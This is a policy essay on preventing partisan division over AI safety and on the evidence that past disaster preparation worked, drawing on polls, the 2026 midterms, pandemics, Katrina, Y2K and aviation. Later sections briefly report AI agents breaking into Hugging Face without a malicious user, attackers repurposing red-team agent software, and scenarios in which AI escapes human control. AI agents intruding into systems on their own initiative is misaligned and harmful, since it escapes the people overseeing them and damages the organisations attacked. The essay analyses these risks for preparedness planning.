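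Canada did not split along party lines over COVID-19 as the United States did, at least at first. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues examined politicians' social media posts, Google searches and a public survey. They found no member of parliament from any party playing down the pandemic, and no partisan divide in how seriously the public took it. Canada differs from the United States in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that the politicians caused the public's agreement, but it does show that a pandemic need not divide voters by party from the start.

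The agreement weakened when people began to argue about the policy tools instead of the danger. In early 2022, truckers protesting vaccine mandates blocked central Ottawa, and several prominent Conservatives supported them. Agreement could weaken in the same way during an AI crisis if people agree that a system is dangerous and then learn that the government wants to shut down their network.

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how leaders' cues affect responses to misinformation. Researchers randomly assigned American adults to receive information about a new vaccine, misinformation about it, or misinformation followed by a correction attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders.

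The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. The correction reduced that belief only when it came from leaders of the person's own party, and it worked about equally well for Democrats and Republicans. This suggests the parties diverged over vaccines mainly because their leaders told them different things. The experiment measured beliefs, though, and people may be harder to persuade when they have to act.

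### Where American opinion on AI stands

Polls on AI seem to contradict one another. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Pew found almost no difference between the parties. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a 65-point gap on one question in early 2026. Two polls from that autumn fall in between. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents results from AP-NORC. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is from Navigator Research, a progressive-leaning pollster.

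| Statement | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop | 36% | 54% | 18 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
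| Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The first question is about feelings towards AI, while the last names two politicians and so measures party loyalty as much as views on AI. Annenberg asked the same question about seven other issues, and AI regulation had the smallest gap. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gaps were 75 or 76 points. Opinion on AI regulation can therefore be less polarised than on other issues despite the 65-point gap.

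Trust in regulation probably depends on who is in power. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, but less likely to trust the European Union. People who are equally worried about AI can trust different governments to deal with it.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which was new to the poll, had a gap of only 1 point. The newspaper's claim that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies is overstated, since 35% of them said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

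The 1-point gap in concern is less reassuring than it looks because the two parties were moving in opposite directions in Pew's polls. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while the share of Republicans fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025. The 2025 poll may have been taken just as Democrats' concern was overtaking Republicans'. Democrats are clearly more worried on the later questions, which fits that explanation, although those questions cover different things.

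Democrats and Republicans still agree on some of the aims that matter most for emergency planning. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Democrats and Republicans also agreed about protecting workers, but differed more over the environment and competition with other countries.

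The disagreement over competition may be the most serious for safety policy. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were divided over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead over countries such as China. A proposal to pause AI development could therefore split people who agree about the danger.

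### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. More than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*.

Much of the argument was about data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans on platforms that included a hard line on data centres.

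AI money went to both parties. AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, favors light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards. Each group has a Republican arm and a Democratic arm.

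The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was within one party, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks grew more cautious after that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

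Most of the Republicans supported by either network lost, but Republicans lost widely that year, so the results are a poor measure of what voters think about AI safety. Similarly, someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about their electricity bill rather than about losing control of AI.

Polls disagree about which party gained from AI as an issue. In September, AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. That same month, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage among voters. After the election, an exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power put Democrats 21 points ahead among battleground voters on AI data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026).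 Climate Power has an interest in that result, but it could be right about data centres even if neither party yet has a clear advantage on AI as a whole.

Some Democrats want AI safety to be their party's issue. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado urged his party's leaders in a letter to make it one of three priorities (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI, which he said would help position Democrats as "the party Americans trust". Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for majority leader, responded with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

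Members of both parties have also worked on legislation together. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft law that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

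In July, Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, whose first supporters included both Trahan and Obernolte's fellow Republican Scott Franklin. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers. Trahan announced an updated version in November.

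Even if Democrats won an election on AI safety, they would need Republican votes to pass such a law. Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Even if the bill passed, President Trump, who has opposed slowing AI development, could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Remedies and their evidence

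**Choosing a less partisan policy setting.** The two Colorado bills are encouraging, but they differed in subject, witnesses and year, so we can't tell how much the setting mattered. In the survey, the gap between the parties also varied with the setting. 51% of Democratic legislators and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% and 31% for self-driving vehicles. A government could put the power to isolate a data centre into an existing law on blackouts and floods, rather than into a new law on AI or policing.

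A bill may lose its substance as its sponsors seek support from both parties. Idaho's legislators reached agreement by dropping the requirement that had divided them. If a bill on AI emergencies could win both parties' support only by leaving out the power to shut anything down, its sponsors would do better to accept a divided vote.

**Using credible messengers from both parties.** The vaccine experiment directly supports this, and a field experiment suggests the same. In October 2021, Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues spent $100,000 showing YouTube users in randomly chosen counties a short video of Donald Trump recommending COVID-19 vaccines. They estimated that it led to about 104,000 additional vaccinations, or 103 in the average county. The result could easily be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.097), but at about a dollar per vaccination, the method is cheap enough to try again.

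Experts may be better messengers for legislators than for the public. Republican and Democratic legislators were about equally willing to consult academics on AI's ethical implications and on security. But experts can become partisan figures, as Anthony Fauci did during the COVID-19 pandemic, so an emergency plan could ask a senior figure from each party to confirm the basic facts within hours of the government's first statement. Both would need a confidential briefing beforehand, and the plan should say who gives it.

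**The parties should agree on triggers for action before anyone knows whom that action will hurt.** The closure of American military bases is some evidence that this can work. Most members of Congress accepted that some bases should close but didn't want to lose their own. From 1988 they let an independent commission draw up each list of closures, which Congress could reject only as a whole. Five rounds closed more than 350 sites. The conflict was mainly between regions rather than parties, so the method may work less well for AI.

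The Budget Control Act of 2011 is a less encouraging example. Congress agreed to automatic spending cuts that both parties disliked, hoping the threat would force them to negotiate a better plan. The negotiations failed, the cuts began in 2013, and Congress then voted several times to soften them. A majority can undo a trigger it no longer likes, though it has to do so in public.

Congress could pass an AI law in 2027 that gives the president defined emergency powers starting in late January 2029. Neither party knows who will be president then, so both have a reason to make the powers useful and to limit them. The drawback is almost two years without the new powers. The conditions for using the powers should also refer to what a model can do and never to a particular company, since Republicans and Democrats increasingly differ in their views of the companies.

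**Cross-party inquiries can help the parties agree on a response.** The commission on the September 2001 attacks had five Republican and five Democratic members. It published a unanimous report in July 2004, and Congress adopted its main proposal for reorganising the intelligence agencies that December. The House voted for a similar commission on the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, but Senate Republicans blocked it.

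Members of Congress are probably more willing to support an inquiry when neither party expects to take most of the blame. Congress should therefore set up a standing AI inquiry before a crisis, with equal numbers from each party and a shared staff. Van Hollen's proposal for a joint committee is closer to this model than a committee meant to win trust for Democrats.

Governments could convene **citizens' assemblies**, in which a randomly chosen group of people hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended much wider access to abortion, and in a referendum the following year, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly gave politicians a way to approach a subject that many had avoided, but public opinion was already changing, so it is hard to know how much difference the assembly made.

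Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) have stronger evidence about the participants themselves. They brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five divisive issues. Compared with a control group, the participants moved closer together on policy and disliked the other party less. Most voters never attend such an event, though, and politicians can ignore its recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them.

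An assembly might help with questions on which experts have no special authority, such as how long a country should tolerate a network shutdown to stop a dangerous AI system. There is little evidence that an assembly could stop a national issue from becoming partisan.

Using messengers from both parties has the best experimental support of these remedies and requires the fewest resources. The evidence for policy settings and early triggers comes from a few cases, but both are worth trying because sponsors have to choose a setting and a date anyway.

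### The case for party conflict

Voters need parties that disagree, because if both main parties support the same AI law, someone who thinks it is too weak or too strict has nobody to vote for. A committee of the American Political Science Association argued in 1950 that the two main American parties were too alike to offer voters a proper choice. The parties are now too far apart on most issues, but the argument still applies to AI. They could reasonably disagree about who should pay displaced workers or how much economic growth to give up for safety.

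The parties can argue about taxes and liability while supporting the same monitoring and emergency procedures. Voters who disagree about those policies can still agree on whether an AI system has escaped and who has the authority to isolate it. They can also express a view without a party's help, as they did in the ballot measures on data centres.

Another objection is that both parties can be wrong together. In 2002 the Senate authorised the Iraq War by 77 votes to 23, with support from most Democrats and almost all Republicans, but the weapons cited to justify it did not exist. Agreement between the parties can also suit an industry. The American Bail Coalition, which was central to drafting Idaho's law, represents bail insurers, who would lose business if courts used software to release more people before trial.

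Jacobson and colleagues warn of "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties support a weak rule for opposite reasons. For example, Democrats may support requiring employers to disclose their use of AI as a first step toward stricter rules, while Republicans may support it in the hope of preventing them. The AI super PACs' support for both parties is another reason to be suspicious of bipartisan agreement, since a company that funds both sides may hope to shape what they agree on.

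Openness would help. Hickok and Rotenberg supported Senator Schumer's bipartisan work on AI in 2023 but objected to his doing much of it in private. Committees could hold public hearings, publish who drafted each clause, and invite at least one witness who opposes the whole bill. Bipartisan support should be treated as much stronger evidence that a law can pass and last than that it is good.

The hardest objection to answer is that issues the parties don't fight over get neglected. Voters in both parties wanted more regulation well before the midterms, but Congress did little. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in September that the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs. After Democrats won, they began debating how to establish safeguards quickly. In this case, an election fight seems to have done more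 to put AI on the agenda than several years of broad agreement.

An issue can be prominent without dividing the parties. In 2006 the British Conservatives, then in opposition, joined environmental campaigners in demanding a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The Labour government adopted the idea, the parties competed over how ambitious to be, and only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. The agreement held for many years, but in 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the law.

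American parties could compete over AI by proposing different safeguards. A Republican might promise stronger protection against Chinese theft of AI models, while a Democrat might promise tougher independent audits. Both would have a reason to keep the issue in the news, and both could still support a shared procedure for stopping a dangerous system.

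## What past preparation achieved

It is hardest to show what spending on monitoring, plans and exercises achieved when no disaster followed. Britain had one confirmed case of SARS in 2003 and three cases of Ebola during the outbreak of 2013 to 2016, and nobody in Britain caught either disease from those patients. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, records that during the Ebola outbreak officials screened travellers at the airports where more than 97% of the relevant passengers arrived. The screening may have helped, but Ebola may also have been unlikely to spread in a country with good hospitals, and the number of cases doesn't show whether screening made a difference.

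When precautions prevent a disaster, people can easily see that little harm occurred and conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. This is known as the preparedness paradox. It is just as easy to credit useless precautions, because someone selling them can cite a year with little harm as proof that they worked.

Four kinds of evidence help distinguish good preparation from good luck. A comparison group shows what happened to people who faced the same danger with less preparation. A near miss tests part of a system without the full harm. An audit checks whether staff are in place and the equipment and phone numbers work. Predictions recorded beforehand keep people from deciding afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

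### Britain plans for influenza and gets a coronavirus

British planners recognised how bad a pandemic could be. In 2019, their worst case for influenza was 820,000 deaths. But their only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered only influenza, and Hallett concluded that they had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She found that the strategy treated a disaster as inevitable and aimed mainly to manage the casualties. Ministers virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

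Earlier exercises had identified gaps in Britain's preparations. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after Britain's SARS case, drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and care homes. Exercise Alice raised several of these issues again in February 2016, using an imagined outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. In the much larger Exercise Cygnus that October, about 950 people spent three days responding to an imagined flu pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and they listed 22 lessons. Officials had fully dealt with eight of them by June 2020.

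Cygnus was still useful because officials drafted emergency legislation after it, and their draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020. Other cheap preparations got little money. Between 2009 and January 2020, the government committed about £3.8 million to research projects that scientists could start as soon as an outbreak began. By comparison, its main health research funder spends more than £1 billion a year.

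The swine flu pandemic of 2009 had probably made matters worse. It was mild for most people, and Hallett thinks it gave British governments a false sense of security. An official review praised the response but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. After a near miss like this, planners can learn from asking how the same response would have coped if one fact had been worse.

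In 2015, MERS infected 186 people in South Korea and killed 38, and the government then expanded its powers and capacity for testing and contact tracing. By the end of 2020, Britain had recorded about 60 times as many Covid-19 deaths per person as South Korea. The two countries also differed in border controls, mask-wearing and tolerance of surveillance, so preparation explains only part of the gap. But contact tracing was among the recommendations from the British exercises.

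### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first and Britain second, and both later had high death rates from Covid-19. Hallett remarks that Britain was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy.

Researchers disagree about whether the index failed more generally. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that it did not predict how well the mostly rich members of the OECD responded. In *The Lancet*, Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and found no meaningful link between such indices and either infections or deaths per infection. They did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), however, looked at excess deaths, which include deaths that nobody attributed to Covid-19.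 After adjusting for the age of each population, they found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates on average.

Adjustments like these can reverse a result. Suppose a rich country records all of its 2,000 deaths per million people, while a poor country records only one death in ten, or 300 per million. The poor country's real toll is 3,000 per million, but the official figures make it look far better prepared. Age distorts the comparison in the same direction, because Covid-19 mostly killed older people and rich countries have older populations.

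That is a good reason to distrust the early studies that used official death counts, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for missing deaths and age. Some of Ledesma's co-authors helped build the index, and countries that score well have many other advantages. The index may be right on average but still of little use to any one government. For example, it could not show that Americans would split along party lines over the virus.

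### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, about 300 American officials met in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, trapped people who had no cars and killed more than 60,000. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, and estimates of its death toll range from about 1,400 to 1,800.

The real storm differed from the one in the exercise, and far more people left beforehand than the exercise had assumed, so the lower toll doesn't show that the exercise saved tens of thousands of lives. Comparing the parts of the plan is more informative. The planners had worked out where to set up emergency medical sites, and Louisiana used that work during Katrina. They had not finished the transport plan, partly because a lack of money delayed the follow-up workshops. Buses did not reach the crowds at the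 Superdome stadium in large numbers until about three days after the storm.

Hurricane Ivan threatened New Orleans in September 2004 before turning away, and people who fled sat in traffic for ten hours or more. Louisiana then rewrote its plan for making motorways one-way, which improved the evacuation ahead of Hurricane Katrina, when more than a million people got out.

The same officials faced the same storm, so the contrast between finished and unfinished plans is fairly strong evidence that planning helped. It probably overstates the value of planning a little, since people tend to finish the easy parts first.

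### Paying for a disaster that does not come

Many computer programs of the 1990s stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion or more on repairs, and the new year brought only scattered failures. One disrupted American spy satellites for several days. In another, a hospital computer in Sheffield got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and 154 of them received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome.

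The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted. Countries and small firms that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot, so it would often have been cheaper to fix systems after they failed. The British software engineer Martyn Thomas, who had advised companies on the repairs, replied that engineers had found and removed many serious faults in time.

Quiggin's comparison group is weaker than it looks because countries that started late could install software that American suppliers had already repaired, and countries with fewer computers had less to break. The audits are better evidence. Engineers who set a system's clock forward and saw it crash knew the fault was real, though not that they had to fix it in advance. Repairing the computers in banks and power stations early was probably right, but a school that found its timetable program broken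 in January could have managed without it for a week.

The American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976 did more direct harm. A new virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one, and scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine appears to have caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, or about one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December.

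A false alarm doesn't prove that preparing was a mistake. In their 1978 study of the swine flu affair, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised the government for treating vaccine production and vaccination as a single decision. It could have made the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and started injections only if the virus reappeared. But flu can spread faster than nurses can vaccinate people, so waiting would have led to more deaths in a real pandemic. By October, though, the virus had been absent for months, and the government had set no point at which to reconsider.

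### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but it had no good way to warn those of other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before passing anything on. The regulator generally waives penalties for someone who broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days. People have sent in more than two million reports, which analysts use to warn about problems such as a misleading chart or a confusing runway sign.

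Flying has become far safer since then, but engines, simulators and collision warnings have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often a mistake occurs. The evidence for the system is modest and consists mostly of individual cases in which someone reported a danger and someone else removed it. But the system costs little and doesn't require anyone to predict which disaster will happen.

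### What the 2018 warning got right

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is one of the best-known early predictions of how AI could be misused. Its 26 authors considered attacks that were already possible or plausible within five years. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, and to make some new ones possible. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

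| Described in 2018 | By early 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals imitate someone the victim knows | In 2019 a cloned voice reportedly tricked a British energy firm out of about €220,000 | In 2024 a fake video meeting cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million |
| Realistic fake videos of political leaders | A crude video of Ukraine's president telling troops to surrender fooled few people | Convincing fakes are cheap to make |
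| AI finds software flaws and carries out attacks | Mostly research demonstrations | AI agents attack organisations in several sectors |
| Drones and robots attack on their own | Drones are common in war, but people fly most of them | More drones steer themselves, but no known attack resembles the report's cleaning robot that kills a minister |

Brundage and colleagues were right about the general direction, and few people had set it out so fully at the time. Their timing is harder to grade because they gave two different limits. Their report gave five years, while a co-author quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* spoke of "the next five to ten years". Automated hacking took more than five years to arrive but less than ten. They also attached no probabilities to their scenarios and said that these were not definitive forecasts, so nobody can score them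 as researchers scored the forecasting tournament.

The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only attacks by people who meant harm. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had no malicious user, so the report did not cover that kind of incident. A company that had used the report as its full list of dangers would have missed this one.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

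Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made predictions that are easier to check. In a 2024 passage quoted by the compliance company ISMS.online, it said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In May 2025, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, so attacks would increase on systems that lacked the latest security fixes. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%.

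The rise in AI-assisted attacks came when expected. On 24 November 2026 the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out a break-in, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness.

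Developers originally designed this software for red teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find flaws. Brundage and colleagues seem to have been right both to recommend much more red teaming and to warn that tools for finding flaws would help attackers as well as defenders.

The evidence for the rise has some gaps. The agency that made the prediction also reported the result, and the rise was described as "marked" without a figure. Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because attackers can break in more often through old flaws before anyone exploits the new ones.

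The NCSC also said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which fits its observation that the weaknesses were old. But this is a judgement about what would have happened, made by the agency that has recommended those practices for years. A comparison group would be more convincing. The British government says that organisations using the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyberattacks. Firms that join the scheme are probably more careful in other ways too, but the gap is large enough that the controls probably explain some of it.

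The words "it had seen" also matter because the count excludes attacks that nobody noticed. The AI agents were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that future ones might not be.

### Whether the warnings changed anyone's preparations

AI developers did some of what Brundage and colleagues proposed. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it worried about misuse, and released the model in stages over nine months. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through a service it controlled, much like the "central access" model in their report. The largest developers now routinely red-team their models before release.

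The report's influence is hard to determine. Three of its authors, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, worked at OpenAI when it came out, and Brundage joined later. Amodei and Clark later helped found Anthropic. These authors might have pressed for the same measures without writing the report. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to provide access through a controlled service, because it could charge for each use. Many of the autumn attacks used open models, which shows that one developer's restraint achieves little once others release something similar.

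Governments and ordinary companies changed less. In 2024, six years after the report, Wasil and colleagues noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report contained no AI-related risk. In a 2026 speech summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that his agency still saw far too many significant incidents that were possible because the basics were missing. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

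The warnings were mostly accurate, but many of the people who needed to act on them didn't. Better forecasts would probably not have helped much. A small company skips security updates because nobody there has the job of installing them and some of the harm falls on customers, not because it doubts that criminals will use AI. Brundage and colleagues foresaw this too, and suggested that regulation might be needed where the victims of an attack can't improve the defences themselves.

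### Which lessons carry over to AI

Finishing the plan matters as much for AI as for hurricanes. Hallett recommends that governments publish the findings of each pandemic exercise within three months and a plan of action within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. AI exercises could follow the same rule, perhaps with shorter deadlines, because AI agents may gain new abilities before a six-month plan is ready.

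The lesson of 1976 also applies to AI. A government can prepare to isolate a data centre even when the evidence is weak, but it should wait for stronger evidence before ordering the isolation. It should also set a date for reconsidering the plan.

Confidential reporting would suit AI laboratories and the companies that use their models. Anthropic found its own incidents in 2026 only because OpenAI had disclosed one, which is roughly how warnings should spread between airlines. But this kind of reporting fits AI less well than it fits aviation. Pilots are endangered by their own mistakes, whereas much of the harm from an AI developer's mistake falls on strangers. Old aviation reports also stay useful because airliners of the same type fly for decades, while a report about an AI model may describe a system that its developer replaced months ago.

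Faster attacks also weaken the lesson that ordinary good practice is enough. Suppose a company installs security updates every 30 days and attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw, so the company always updates just in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the same routine leaves the company exposed to about 90% of new flaws for some time before the next update. New Zealand's NCSC therefore advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and to prepare to detect them and recover.

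The British advice changed within a week. On 1 December 2026, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Two AI models had just broken through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, which had no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a news summary, reports that the agency wants companies to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a well-run company might do better. But past attacks are a poor guide to how long the old precautions will keep working.

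Unlike hurricanes, attackers also adapt. If every hospital adopts the same defence, criminals have a strong reason to look for a way around it, and AI makes that search easier. A plan that works in one attack may therefore work less well in the next.

Fixing a failure after it happens, as a school could have done with the millennium bug, does not work when the harm is irreversible. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, there might be no comparison group and no recognised near miss.

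Governments can start on predictions and audits now. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team challenged the results. An auditor could similarly test an AI plan by having someone disconnect a real but unimportant data centre at an hour the staff did not expect, and timing the disconnection.
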